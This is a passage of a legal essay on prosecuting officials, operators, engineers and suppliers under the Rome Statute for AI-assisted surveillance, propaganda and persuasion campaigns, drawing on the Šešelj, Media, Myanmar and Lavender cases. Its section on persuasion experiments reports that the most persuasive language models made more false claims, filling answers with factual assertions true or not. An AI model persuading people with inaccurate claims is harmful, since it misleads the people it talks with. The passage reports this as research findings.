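Most of the speeches in Šešelj's case failed this test. He had threatened "rivers of blood" if Bosnia declared independence and urged supporters to "clean" the left bank of the river Drina. The appeals judges thought such language could have prompted people to commit crimes. But in some instances the crimes came long after the speech, and the evidence of influence was circumstantial. Karnavas, in *The Šešelj Appeal Judgement*, quotes the judges as saying that after a significant gap "other factors may have influenced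 the conduct of the perpetrators". The *Media* judges had been just as strict. They accepted that RTLM stirred up ethnic hatred before 6 April, but found no proof that those broadcasts contributed substantially to the killings that followed.

The Hrtkovci speech was different because the expulsions followed soon after it and in the same place. Šešelj had great influence over his listeners, some of whom saw him "as if he were a god", and members of his audience did what he had described.

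Badar and Florijančič (2020), in *The Prosecutor v. Vojislav Šešelj*, think it absurd that only one speech out of so much propaganda was found criminal. They want courts to draw on social science and take a broader view of causation. They have a point, since one speech rarely changes people. But if adding to a climate of hatred were enough for guilt, thousands of journalists, teachers and politicians would be responsible for the same murders, and a court would have no way to say whose contribution mattered.

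### Proving instigation through a recommender system

A speaker at a rally has the audience in front of them, but a recommender system assembles a separate feed for each user, so a prosecutor would have to start from a killing and work backwards to what the killer had been shown.

The prosecutor would need account records showing that the post appeared on the killer's screen before he acted. The prosecutor would also need to show that the ranking put it there, since he might have searched for it or received it from his brother. Platforms can often determine this because they routinely compare versions of a feed to see which keeps people watching longer. If the post would have been at the top of his feed without the engineer's change, the change contributed nothing.

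The prosecution must then show that the post influenced the perpetrator. A confession would help, as would messages in which he repeated the story to friends, or evidence that he went to an address the post had published. The defence would look for other causes, such as an order, a threat, money or an old quarrel over land. Finally, someone must have meant the system to have this effect, so a ranking formula that nobody designed to promote violence has no instigator.

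### Facebook in Myanmar

Nobody has yet attempted this in court. The nearest case is Myanmar, where the army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh in 2017. The ICC can investigate the deportation because part of the crime took place in Bangladesh, a member state.

*Deconstructed Reality, Tangible Harm* (Nascimento, 2025) describes how propaganda against the Rohingya worked in Myanmar. Many people there used little of the internet beyond Facebook, and they trusted it because the authorities published official statements on it. According to reports she cites, soldiers ran fan pages for pop stars, gathered more than a million followers and then switched the pages to messages against the Rohingya. Others imitated Rohingya accounts to make the Rohingya appear to be spreading violence. Earlier, a viral post accused Muslim men of a rape that had not happened, and one Muslim and one Buddhist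 died in the riots that followed.

A UN fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that the role of social media had been "significant" and that Facebook had responded slowly and ineffectively. But it did not count Facebook among those responsible for the atrocities (Holvoet 2022, *International Criminal Liability for Spreading Disinformation in the Context of Mass Atrocity*). The mission also said that the extent to which posts had led to real violence still needed to be examined independently and thoroughly. Its findings therefore fall well short of proving that the posts contributed substantially to particular killings.

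In November 2018 Facebook acknowledged that it had not done enough to prevent people from using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. It had few reviewers who understood the country, and its systems could not properly handle Burmese fonts. The admission is useful evidence of what managers knew from then on, but it concerns a failure to act and does not establish whether the feed led anyone to kill.

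Better evidence about the feed came later, in Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022), which quotes an internal company document about a video of Wirathu, a monk notorious for attacks on Muslims. More than 70 per cent of the video's views came from "chaining", in which the platform plays one video after another, so most viewers had not sought it out. This is close to the evidence a prosecutor would need to show that the ranking delivered the message. But the document covers views after the main killings and does not single out viewers who took part in them.

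Proof would be even harder in Myanmar, for two reasons. Nascimento notes that most users there shared posts by copying and pasting the text, so the records of shares and recommendations miss much of the spread. Also, soldiers did most of the killing, and soldiers act on orders, so the posts are more likely to have influenced the civilians who joined in.

Nascimento thinks one post was incitement to genocide under existing law. In October 2017 the army's commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, told 2.9 million followers that defending the nation's race, religion, culture and interests was a duty of every citizen. She argues that, after years of official claims that the Rohingya were invaders, readers would take this as a duty to act against them. Some may have, but the sentence could equally be a plea for recruits or political support, and ambiguous words are not enough for a conviction. The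 conduct of a commander's troops is better evidence against him. In November 2024 the ICC prosecutor applied for a warrant against Min Aung Hlaing for deportation and persecution.

Complaints against Facebook itself have gone to other bodies. In December 2021, Rohingya refugees sued the company in California for $150 billion, but a federal judge later dismissed the suit because it was filed too late. In January 2025, a Rohingya activist and two legal groups asked the US financial regulator to investigate whether the company had misled investors about its part in the violence. Neither proceeding could lead to a criminal conviction, and no international prosecutor has charged a Facebook manager.

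### How far AI changes people's minds

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, reports the largest recent experiments on AI persuasion, with 76,977 adults in Britain. Each participant rated a political statement on a 100-point scale. Most then chatted with one of 19 language models that tried to change their mind, and all participants rated the statement again at the end. The statements covered 707 issues.

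The version that the researchers built to be as persuasive as possible shifted people's views by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among those who had disagreed at the start. Chatting with a model was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than reading a written message from it. More than a third of the effect remained a month later. The most persuasive models also made more false claims, because they persuaded mainly by filling their answers with factual claims, true or not.

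Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than a point. This weakens any theory of Case B that relies on personalised messages being unusually persuasive, though the evidence is mixed. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either a human or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had a few personal facts about its opponent, it was more persuasive than the human debater in 64 per cent of the pairs where the two were not equally persuasive. Without those facts, it did no better than a human.

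Effects on voters are smaller where opinions are already firm. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) tested AI models that argued for a candidate in conversations with voters. Before the 2024 American election, the model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points out of 100 in her favour, and the one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points in his. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by around 10 points.

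There is also some evidence on ranking, which is closer to the recommender system in Case B. Andrew Guess and colleagues, in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), gave some American users of Facebook and Instagram a chronological feed for three months in 2020. This greatly changed what people saw but hardly changed their political attitudes. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues, in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), found that moving hostile political posts up or down in the X feeds of 1,256 people for about ten days did shift their feelings towards the other party, by about 2 points out of 100.

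### From an average to a killer

A prosecutor could call an expert to explain these results, which would show that a ministry's campaign was capable of influencing people, but not that it influenced the defendant. An average shift of ten points may mean that everyone moved ten points, or that one person in ten changed their mind completely and the rest did not move. The experiments also did not measure anything like a willingness to kill, and a person who becomes 15 points more hostile to immigration is still very unlikely to attack a neighbour.

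David Yanagizawa-Drott's *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014) compared Rwandan villages that could receive the radio station RTLM with similar villages where hills blocked the signal. It estimated that the station was responsible for about 10 per cent of participation in the violence, or some 51,000 perpetrators. This is about as good as such evidence gets, yet it gives only a roughly one in ten chance that a given perpetrator, about whom nothing else is known, would have stayed at home without the radio. The law requires only that the words contributed substantially to the crime, even if he would have taken part anyway, but the study cannot show which of the other nine in ten the broadcasts influenced. The political scientist Scott Straus interviewed convicted perpetrators in Rwandan prisons, and they mostly described neighbours and local officials recruiting them face to face.

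The *Media* judges did not demand such proof for each killer. They found that the broadcasts after 6 April had contributed substantially to the killing of large numbers of Tutsis. That inference was reasonable because the station told its whole audience the same thing while the killings were going on. The inference is much weaker when each person sees something different. To prosecute a personalised campaign, a prosecutor would need records tying particular messages to particular killers, and should probably focus on a few well-documented killings rather than make a claim about the whole country.

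### Lies without hatred or violence

Much manipulation does not attack a group or lead to a listed crime. *Old Propaganda, New Technology* (Nguyen, 2026) describes a deepfake (a realistic AI fabrication) from March 2022 in which President Volodymyr Zelensky seemed to tell Ukrainian troops to surrender. Hackers briefly got it onto a television station, and Zelensky replied within hours with a genuine video. In a later deepfake, Ukraine's top general appeared to announce a coup. Such videos may be lawful under the law of war, which permits deception of enemy forces. It does forbid perfidy, which means killing or wounding an enemy after winning his trust with a false claim to legal protection, such as a fake red cross.

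Elections are a clearer gap, because nothing in the Rome Statute makes it a crime to deceive voters. In December 2024 Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence reports of a covert campaign on TikTok. Taking part in public affairs is a fundamental right, so a government that gave a minority false polling dates might be depriving it of that right on discriminatory grounds. That would be persecution only if the deprivation were severe enough and connected to another crime under the Statute.

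| Lie | Does an existing international crime cover it? |
|---|---|
| A fake video telling enemy troops to surrender | Usually not, because the law of war permits ruses |
| A fake alert that sends civilians down a road where gunners are waiting | Yes, as murder or an attack on civilians |
| Fake videos meant to swing an election | No |
| A false denial that helps killers continue | Possibly, as participation in the killings |
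| Fabricated footage that someone knowingly submits to the ICC as evidence | Yes, as an offence against the court's own work |

Two cases that Holvoet discusses show how hard it is to prosecute cover-ups. Milan Gvero, a Bosnian Serb general, spread false assurances about the attack on Srebrenica in July 1995. ICTY trial judges treated this as part of his contribution to the forced removal of the town's people and sentenced him to five years, but he died before his appeal was decided. Callixte Mbarushimana, an official of a Rwandan rebel group, issued press releases denying that its fighters killed civilians in eastern Congo, and once blamed the other side for the deaths. In 2011 two of three ICC judges refused to send him to trial. Judge Sanji Monageng dissented, arguing that leaders who could count on his denials found it easier to order the next attack. Holvoet agrees. The argument is strong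 only if the spokesman and the killers agreed on the lie beforehand, rather than the spokesman just defending his side afterwards.

These gaps result from the Statute's design. It punishes harm to people and groups, and it punishes speech only to the extent that the speech contributes to that harm. The exception is incitement to genocide, which Smulders (2026), in *International law and the challenge of disinformation*, calls the only recognised substantive speech crime. The drafters did not make deceiving people a crime in itself, and Article 22 stops judges from adding that crime.

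### Proposals for new speech crimes

The United Nations considered a broader offence than direct incitement before it adopted the Genocide Convention. Nascimento recalls that the Secretary-General's 1947 draft would have punished public propaganda "tending by their systematic and hateful character to provoke genocide". According to the draft, such propaganda could be more dangerous than direct incitement because it persuades ordinary people that the victims threaten the nation. States dropped the clause for fear of restricting free speech.

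Gregory Gordon, an American law professor and former prosecutor at the Rwanda tribunal, proposed the most complete reform in *Atrocity Speech Law* (2017). He would make incitement punishable for crimes against humanity and war crimes as well as genocide, even if nobody acts on it. He would also add an offence of "speech abetting" for people who encourage atrocities already under way, when it is too late to have instigated them. Badar and Florijančič propose a narrower change: adding incitement to crimes against humanity to the planned convention on those crimes. States could consider this when they negotiate the treaty, which they are due to do in 2028 and 2029.

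Nascimento proposes a crime of computational propaganda, covering the systematic creation or spread of fake news through tools such as bots and fake accounts, with intent to harm a group that the Genocide Convention protects. She argues that regulating platforms was not enough in Myanmar, where propagandists kept copies of deleted texts on other sites for people to repost. She answers the free-speech objection by arguing that hate campaigns silence their victims, so more speech is no remedy for them.

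That reply is fair, but "intent to harm" is much vaguer than intent to destroy. A politician who wants a minority to lose its subsidies intends to harm it in some sense. Nascimento also reports that Myanmar's own government used complaints about fake news to silence journalists and human rights defenders, which is a strong argument against giving governments such an offence. *Synthetic Media as a Risk Factor for Genocide* (Albader, 2025) instead suggests banning AI-generated images and videos that are likely to incite violence or genocide. But that ban could cover survivors' AI reconstruction of a real massacre, which might well provoke revenge attacks.

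Concerns about free expression rest partly on experience. According to Open Society Justice Initiative's *The Prosecutor v. Nahimana et al*, officials in Chad, Ethiopia and the Democratic Republic of Congo used the *Media* trial judgment to justify jailing or harassing journalists. States often copy international crimes into their own codes, and no independent prosecutor in The Hague controls how they use them. Extending the crime of incitement to cover crimes against humanity seems the safest of the proposals. The words would still have to call directly for crimes such as murder or deportation, so nearly all disinformation would not be covered.

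### Both charges in Case B

Suppose that in Case B, crowds kill 300 members of the minority in 12 towns over a month. The ministry's messages mostly accuse the minority of hoarding weapons and poisoning wells, and the ministry keeps sending them after the first deaths.

For persecution, the prosecutor must first prove that there was an attack under a state policy. Nobody ordered the crowds onto the streets, so the evidence of a policy would have to come from the propaganda campaign. Messages praising the first killings would be good evidence that the state actively encouraged the attack, while well-poisoning stories alone would leave room for doubt. Once there is an attack, messages the ministry sent during it can count as persecution, even if they did not call for any action. Earlier messages can help to prove the policy, but under the approach the judges took in the *Media* case, they are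 not acts of persecution.

Personalisation complicates this charge because the ministry aimed its messages at other people, so members of the minority may never have seen what it said about them. A prosecutor would rely less on insult and more on what followed, calling witnesses to testify that they closed their shops, kept their children home from school or fled. A court should find it easier to treat that harm as severe than insult alone.

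To prove instigation, the prosecutor would examine each of the 12 towns separately. In one town, the records show that the ministry's story about a poisoned well reached 40 men on a Thursday, several of them forwarded it that evening, and on Friday they killed the family it named. The prosecutor would have a strong case there against whoever designed the message to have that effect. In another town, a militia commander gave the order and the killers had no smartphones, so the charge would fail. The prosecutor might prove instigation in only three of the 12 towns, but three massacres are grave enough for a long sentence.

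Whether the engineer contributed substantially to what happened in those three towns would depend on the ranking records. He did if his tuning took the story from a few dozen feeds to those of every young man in the district, but he probably did not if the ministry had paid to place it at the top regardless of his tuning.

If nobody had died, and nobody had attempted any other crime against the minority, both charges would fail at the ICC. Even if the ministry sent the same stories to the same 5 million people every day for a year, only a direct call to genocide would be an offence.

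## What officials, operators and developers must have done

None of the four people in Case A physically harms a detainee, and none of the four in Case B kills anyone. To convict any of them, a prosecutor must prove that the person's conduct fits a mode of liability. Article 25(3) of the Rome Statute lists most of these modes, and Article 28 adds the responsibility of superiors. Each mode also has its own mental element, so a charge can fail even when the conduct fits.

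The ICC prosecutor's office intends to pursue "both the perpetrators and the facilitators", according to its final cyber policy, as quoted by GMA Network. It is less clear how these rules apply when software sits between the official and the victim, and in 2025 the ICCBA asked the office to explain this. Coco thinks the existing modes of liability suit people who deliberately use AI as a tool, but become harder to apply as systems become more autonomous.

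### The minister's orders and plans

Ordering is the simplest charge against the minister in Case A. For this charge, someone in authority must instruct another person to commit a crime, and the other person must then commit or attempt it. The prosecutor would rely on the minister's approval of the detentions, because an instruction to build a platform is not an instruction to detain anyone. In Case B the minister ordered the messages but not the killings, so ordering covers only crimes that the messages themselves amount to, such as persecution.

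Prosecutors often prefer to charge a leader with committing the crime, because this makes him a principal rather than an accessory. ICC judges have held that a leader can commit a crime through an organisation he controls. The German scholar Claus Roxin developed this idea in 1963 with Adolf Eichmann in mind. The organisation must have a strict hierarchy and enough interchangeable members that, if one refuses an order, another will carry it out. Judge Christine Van den Wyngaert objected in 2012 that the Statute refers to acting through another "person", not an organisation, but the ICC's appeals judges upheld the approach in 2022.

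A national police force would usually qualify. The platform tightens the minister's control over the force, because work done by software does not depend on officers who might refuse an order or warn a neighbour to leave town. Some scholars would go further and treat the AI system as the "other person", since the Statute does not require that person to be criminally responsible. Coco disagrees, writing that an AI system "is not being used 'like an instrument'; it is an instrument". The minister in Case A therefore commits the crime through the police, using software. In Case B he cannot commit the killings through the crowds, because the rioters do not belong to a hierarchy he commands.

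He might also be a co-perpetrator, meaning someone who commits a crime with others under a common plan. At the ICC, his contribution must be essential, meaning the plan would have failed without it. In Coco's example, a general launches an autonomous weapon in a city after a data analyst has hidden its false positives and an engineer has overridden its safeguards. All three are co-perpetrators if they agreed to this plan and each task was essential.

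The minister in Case A easily meets that test, but the engineer may not. If the police could have found the same 12,000 people from census records and informers, the scoring model sped up the detentions but was not essential to them. A prosecutor would need evidence that the ministry had tried to find these people by hand and failed, or had put off the arrests until the model was ready.

The Yugoslavia tribunal used a looser doctrine, joint criminal enterprise, under which a significant contribution to a shared criminal plan is enough. In its extended form, members are also liable for foreseeable crimes outside the plan. The ICC has not adopted the doctrine, and the Cambodian tribunal held that the extended form was not part of customary law in the 1970s. A national court might still apply the basic form, which would make it easier to treat the engineer as a principal. But he would have to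 share the plan, and working in the same ministry does not prove that.

### Failing to stop subordinates

Suppose police in Case A also beat detainees, and the minister neither ordered nor planned the beatings. Under Article 28 he can still be guilty for failing to act. He must have had effective control over the officers, meaning that he was actually able to prevent or punish their crimes. He must also have failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or stop the beatings or to have the authorities investigate them. The mental test is harder to meet for civilian superiors than for military commanders.

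The ICC's warrants against Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu and former defence minister Yoav Gallant allege this form of responsibility for attacks on civilians in Gaza. Opinio Juris' *Netanyahu and Gallant ICC Arrest Warrants* (2024) suggests that judging whether those attacks were lawful might involve examining the military's AI targeting systems.

A superior need only do what is feasible. In June 2018 the ICC's appeals judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose militia had killed and raped civilians in the Central African Republic. The majority thought the trial judges had given too little weight to the difficulties of commanding troops abroad. The minister in Case A could hardly claim such difficulties if one instruction to the operator would stop the flow of names.

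In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) want judges to treat AI systems as "digital subordinates". Commanders would have to test, monitor and correct these systems much as they train and supervise soldiers. A commander who let a system run unchecked would be held responsible if it selected civilians as targets.

The proposal to treat software as a subordinate has a sensible aim, but it does not fit Article 28. The article applies only when subordinates commit crimes, and software cannot form the necessary intent. Coco points out that controlling an algorithm differs from having authority over people. A commander also cannot refer a model for prosecution, and Scharf and Bazzy themselves accept that any discipline must fall on a human. Stretching the word "subordinate" may also conflict with Article 22's rule that definitions of crimes be read strictly,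 although lawyers disagree about whether that rule applies to modes of liability.

Surveillance cases rarely require treating an AI system as a subordinate. The police in Case A are human subordinates, and a superior can be held responsible for how they use the platform. Even if the platform locked flagged people inside their district with no officer involved, the minister who had ordered that design would be using the platform as an instrument to confine them. He would be a perpetrator, so prosecutors would not need to identify a subordinate.

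Scharf and Bazzy also describe developers and procurement officers as de facto commanders. That description doesn't fit the engineer in Case A, because Article 28 makes commanders liable for failing to use a power they have, and he cannot order a police officer to release anyone.

### The operator and the instrument

The operator in Case A runs the platform that collects and scores the minority's records. If that surveillance is persecution, he commits it directly, even though software does the calculating, just as a person who fires a gun commits the killing.

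He also passes 20,000 names to the police, who carry out the detentions, and for that he is more naturally an accomplice. A platform that sends out those names automates much of the work done by Waldemar Klingelhöfer, a Nazi officer whom American judges tried at Nuremberg in 1947 and 1948. Klingelhöfer had found and evaluated lists of Communist officials and given them to the executive branch of his unit. The judges held that this made him an accessory to the executions.

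Coco considers the intelligence officer on whom Case A is based only as a possible aider and abettor of persecution, because the officer's system makes it easier for others to detain people. That is the safer charge, but it leaves out the surveillance itself. If a court accepts that the surveillance was part of the persecution, the person running it is a principal.

If the platform sends flags straight to police phones, an operator may only switch it on, choose the threshold and keep it running, but those are still acts. Coco adds that a user with a legal duty to stop a system can commit a crime by omission if he deliberately leaves it running once he sees what it is doing. An engineer who merely monitors the system and has no such duty does not commit a crime by omission.

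If the messages in Case B publicly call for genocide, the operator who releases them is the one inciting. He can be liable for the killings that follow at most as an instigator or accomplice.

### How large and how remote the help must be

Article 25(3)(c) covers anyone who "aids, abets or otherwise assists", including by providing the means for a crime. The Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals required the help to have a substantial effect on the crime. The helper and the perpetrator did not need to have an agreement, and the perpetrator did not even need to know about the help. The help could also be given long before the crime and far from it, so a developer can be an accomplice to detentions in a city he has never visited.

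The ICC may require less than a substantial contribution to the crime. In the 2016 case about bribed witnesses, the trial judges required only that the assistance had some effect on the offence. Coco cites scholars who would read the "substantial" requirement into the Statute. Rethinking SLIC, a blog on accomplice liability, says paragraph (c) sets no fixed threshold but requires a purpose of facilitating the crime, while under paragraph (d) knowing the group's intention can be enough.

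Paragraph (d) applies when a group of people acting with a common purpose commits the crime. The contributor need not belong to the group. The leading case is against Germain Katanga, whose militia attacked the Congolese village of Bogoro in February 2003. Prosecutors charged him as a principal, but the judges found that the prosecutors had not proved he controlled the militia closely enough. In 2014 the judges convicted him as a contributor because he had helped obtain and distribute the weapons for the attack, and sentenced him to 12 years in prison.

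Under the Katanga judges' approach, a supplier's contribution would have to be significant and connected with the crime itself, not only with the group's general activities. The judges acquitted Katanga of being an accessory to rape and sexual slavery because those crimes had not been shown to be part of the group's common purpose. By the same reasoning, a supplier who contributes to mass detention would not be liable for every other crime the police commit.

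| Mode of liability | Contribution required |
|---|---|
| Co-perpetration at the ICC | Essential: the plan would have failed without it |
| Joint criminal enterprise at the older tribunals | Significant |
| Aiding and abetting at the older tribunals | A substantial effect on the crime |
| Aiding and abetting at the ICC | Some effect, with no settled threshold |
| Contribution to a group crime at the ICC | Significant, and connected with the crime |

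Coco argues that a supplier who provides or maintains an AI system, knowing that the client means to use it for crimes, may fall under paragraph (d). Maintenance matters because it adds new contributions after the sale. A firm that sold a database to a ministry before the crimes and had no further contact made only one contribution. If its staff had fixed the alert system every month during the detentions, it would be much easier to connect their work with particular arrests.

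### The dispute over specific direction

A supplier's lawyer would argue that the firm was helping a government, not its crimes. The Yugoslavia tribunal's appeals judges once accepted a version of that argument. Momčilo Perišić, the chief of the Yugoslav army's general staff, had sent weapons, ammunition, fuel and officers to the Bosnian Serb army. Trial judges sentenced him to 27 years in 2011 for aiding crimes that included the Srebrenica massacre. In February 2013 the appeals judges acquitted him. They held that aid must be "specifically directed" at the crimes, and that judges must examine this expressly when the helper is remote from them. They found that Perišić's aid had gone to the Bosnian Serb army's general war effort, which included lawful fighting.

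Two other appeals panels soon disagreed. In September 2013 judges at the Special Court for Sierra Leone held that customary law did not require specific direction, and upheld the 50-year sentence of Charles Taylor, the former president of Liberia, who had supplied arms to rebels in Sierra Leone. In January 2014 a different panel of the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeals judges reached the same conclusion in *Šainović*, a case about the expulsion of Albanians from Kosovo, after reviewing the laws of many countries and the trials that followed the Second World War.

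The judges refused the prosecutor's request to reconsider Perišić's acquittal. But in 2015 the appeals judges ordered a retrial of two Serbian security officials, partly because the trial judges had required specific direction. The retrial ended in convictions.

The later judgments, which rejected the *Perišić* test, have the better argument. Under that test, a supplier could arm a force that kills prisoners every week and escape conviction because the force also uses the same rifles at the front. The ICC has not settled the matter, and the "purpose" requirement in paragraph (c) may have a similar effect there. Still, *Perišić* reflected a real worry that people could be convicted for giving general assistance that also has lawful uses. General-purpose software makes this problem worse, since a ministry may use the same servers to pay pensions and to manage detention without trial.

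### From a custom classifier to open weights

Even where specific direction is not required, the prosecutor has to prove that the assistance had an effect on the crime. This is easy to prove when a firm builds a classifier to pick out members of one ethnic group from camera footage. Such a classifier has hardly any other use, so supplying it would meet even the *Perišić* test, which requires specific direction, if the ministry used it to decide whom to detain.

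A cloud contract is harder to classify. If a firm rents storage to the whole government and the scoring platform uses a small part of it, the firm contributes to the detentions, but only slightly. The ministry could probably have stored those records elsewhere. That alone does not excuse the supplier, since the tribunals did not require proof that the crime would have failed without the help, but it makes a "substantial" or "significant" contribution harder to show. Such a contribution is easier to show if the firm's engineers design the database that joins travel records to religion, or add computing power so that the ministry can score 2 million people every night.

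A firm that sells subscriptions to a general language model is a step further removed from the campaign. Suppose the ministry in Case B opens 50 ordinary accounts among the firm's millions. The firm has supplied the means of writing the messages, but on the same terms it offers schools and estate agents. Its managers do little that concerns this campaign in particular.

Developers can be more closely involved in the crime because their firm hosts the model and can cut off a customer. If they keep a government ministry's accounts open after learning what it is sending, each renewal is a new act of supply. If they switch off the model's safeguards at the ministry's request, or train a special version on its past propaganda, they are no longer selling a general-purpose product.

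Suppliers of general models negotiate with governments over how their models may be used. In *Code of War*, Bechrakis describes how Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude model for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon branded the company a "supply chain risk", but a federal judge blocked that designation in March 2026. OpenAI reached its own terms with the Pentagon. Bechrakis doubts that outsiders can verify whether these safeguards work in practice. A prosecutor could start with the contract. A clause banning persecution proves little if the firm helped the government get round it, but the power to refuse a use shows that the supplier had a choice.

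Open weights are the files that let anyone run a copy of a model on their own computers. Once a developer has published them, it can't refuse anyone the model and usually can't withdraw copies. The tribunals accepted that help can come long before the crime, so publication could in theory count as providing the means. But a general model's link to any one campaign is very weak, and it would be hard to call its release a significant contribution to killings by a ministry the developer has never dealt with. The case is stronger against a developer who published a model trained to identify one persecuted minority by face while the police were rounding up its members, because that model is much closer to the custom classifier.

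### Many hands, and the machine itself

Besides the problem of many hands, Coco describes a "problem of many things", in which nobody fully controls the influence of large, mixed datasets. Scharf and Bazzy quote the pessimistic conclusion that "no single actor will have contributed enough to the action to be blamed".

Several people can each be fully guilty of the same crime. If two people hold a victim while a third stabs him, all three can be guilty of the killing. Likewise, a minister, an operator and an engineer can each be fully criminally responsible for the same detentions if each makes a sufficient contribution to them.

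The difficulty is mostly proof. Perhaps 60 people worked on the scoring model in Case A, and most of them built login pages or cleaned up addresses. A prosecutor would look for whoever added visits to a place of worship to the score, and whoever set the threshold that produced 20,000 flags. Software teams usually keep records of who changed what and when, and these are more detailed than most secret police files. Someone who corrected spelling errors in the data probably would not be liable, and should not be.

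Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch use the term "hard AI crimes" for cases in which no human is at fault. Some scholars think these cases justify punishing the system itself, but most scholars reject this because software cannot intend a crime or experience punishment. Haberler's *Yapay zeka destekli hedef belirlemede savaş suçu sorumluluğu insanlarda kalıyor* (2026), a Turkish news report, says that two experts, Thomas Weigend and Renato Wolf, share this view and also warn that a gap in responsibility could lead to impunity.

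Convicting the software would not close that gap, and might even help the people responsible by letting them blame it.

Scharf and Bazzy do not want to put AI on trial either. They would treat it as an unindicted "digital co-perpetrator" and convict the humans as its accessories. But an accessory must assist a crime, and Coco notes that there is no crime if an autonomous system did everything and no person had the necessary intent. Calling the system a co-perpetrator only assumes the missing intent.

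### From targeting to surveillance

Scharf and Bazzy's examples all come from war, mainly from Israel's use of AI in Gaza. According to press reports they cite, a system called Lavender scored Palestinians from 1 to 100 on how closely they resembled known militants, and initially flagged as many as 37,000 men. Analysts reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly checking that the person was male. The Israeli military has denied using AI to identify militants.

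The structure is close to Case A, with pooled surveillance records, a score, a movable threshold and a hurried human check. Scharf and Bazzy are right that the people who design the score and set the threshold make much of the real decision. They also argue that prosecuting only the analysts would leave the deficient procedure unchanged, and the same is true of prosecuting only the police officers who act on flags.

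Killing an enemy fighter in war can be lawful, so the dispute over Lavender is largely about its errors, which reports put at up to ten per cent, and about how many bystanders died. A Lavender operator can say that he reasonably believed the target was a fighter. The operator in Case A has no equivalent argument, because detaining people without trial for their ethnicity and religion is unlawful even if the model identifies every one of them correctly, and a more accurate model makes the crime worse.

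A strike is over in seconds, but 12,000 detentions last for months, during which officials can review cases and release people. A minister who has had six months to free the detainees therefore has a much weaker excuse than a commander who had a minute to approve a target. The time available for review also makes the system's autonomy matter less. Scharf and Bazzy's proposals are meant for systems that act unpredictably, whereas the prosecutor in Case A needs to show only that people used a system that worked.

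### Placing the four people

| Person | Case A: surveillance | Case B: propaganda |
|---|---|---|
| Minister | Ordering the detentions or committing them through the police; superior responsibility for abuses he did not order | Ordering whatever crimes the messages amount to; possibly instigating the killings |
| Operator | Directly committing persecution by surveillance; aiding the imprisonment | Directly committing incitement or persecution; possibly instigating the killings |
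| Engineer | Aiding the imprisonment or contributing to a group crime; co-perpetration if he shared the plan and it depended on his model | Aiding persecution; possibly instigating killings through the ranking |
| Outside supplier | Aiding, or contributing to a group crime, if the firm's software and maintenance had enough effect on the detentions | Little basis for a charge over ordinary subscriptions; a better one if the firm adapted the model or kept supplying it after a warning |

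The engineer's role in Case A is the hardest to classify. The scoring model is the part of the platform that singles people out, so his contribution is probably at least substantial. If he also joined the meetings where officials decided how many people to detain, and adjusted the threshold to match the number of beds, he looks more like a co-perpetrator.

In Case B, paragraph (d) may be hard to use for the killings, because the killers do not belong to any organisation that the four people control, and crowds in different towns may share no common purpose with one another, let alone with the ministry. The ministry's officials do share a common purpose, however, and if their messages amount to persecution, the engineer and the supplier can be accessories to it.

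The supplier in Case A sells cameras and database software that thousands of shops and car parks might also buy. His liability would depend heavily on what his firm did after the sale. An invoice for 500 cameras would be little evidence of a link to the detentions, but a work order to connect those cameras to the list of flagged people, dated the same week as the first arrests, would link the firm's work directly to the arrests.

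## What each of them must have known or intended

A work order can link the supplier's cameras to the arrests without showing what he knew about the arrests. A prosecutor must also prove that knowledge, which is usually harder than proving the link when the accused worked far from the detentions.

### Intent and knowledge

Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, a person is by default guilty only if he acted with "intent and knowledge". He intends his conduct if he means to engage in it. He intends a consequence if he means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". He has knowledge of a fact if he is aware of it, and of a result if he is aware that it will follow in the ordinary course of events.

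The second kind of intent matters because few officials want suffering for its own sake. Even if the minister in Case A wanted only a quiet province, he still intended the 12,000 detentions, because he approved them and knew the police would carry them out.

ICC judges now read "will occur" as virtual certainty. In 2007, the judges who reviewed the charges against Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader accused of recruiting children, would have accepted that a person intends a result if he foresees a risk of it and reconciles himself to it. A different panel rejected this in 2009 when reviewing the charges against Jean-Pierre Bemba, reasoning that the drafters could have written "may occur" but did not. Lubanga's trial judges took the same view in 2012, and the appeals judges confirmed in 2014 that the standard is virtual certainty. The ICC's default rule therefore excludes recklessness,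 in which a person sees a serious risk and goes ahead anyway.

The Yugoslavia tribunal set a lower standard for people who order, plan or instigate crimes. In 2004 its appeals judges ruled in the case of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat commander, that knowledge of some risk was not enough and that he had to be aware of a "substantial likelihood" that a crime would follow. They held that a commander who gives an order with that awareness has accepted the crime. Later that year the *Kordić* appeal applied the same test to planning and instigation.

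The two tests can lead to opposite verdicts. Suppose a minister orders the police to clear a district, and an adviser warns him that officers shot unarmed people in four of the last ten such operations. He doesn't want anyone shot, but officers do so again. The Yugoslavia tribunal could have convicted him of ordering murder. At the ICC he could correctly argue that a shooting was likely but far from certain, and the prosecutor would have to rely instead on his responsibility as a superior.

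Scharf and Bazzy think Article 30 can cover people who know of a substantial risk and proceed anyway, and they read Germain Katanga's conviction as an example. The case law is against them. Katanga's judges also applied the virtual certainty standard, and they convicted him because they found that he knew what the fighters meant to do at Bogoro. Scharf and Bazzy would also hold liable anyone who "should have known" what a contribution made possible. That is a negligence standard, which nothing in the Statute's rules on accomplices allows.

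Under the Elements of Crimes, if a definition contains a value judgment such as "severe", the prosecutor must prove only that the accused knew the facts behind that judgment, not that he shared it. The minister's sincere belief that losing one's privacy is a small matter would therefore not help him if he knew those facts. He also gains little by saying that he thought the detentions were legal, since under Article 32 a mistake about whether conduct is a crime under the Statute is no excuse.

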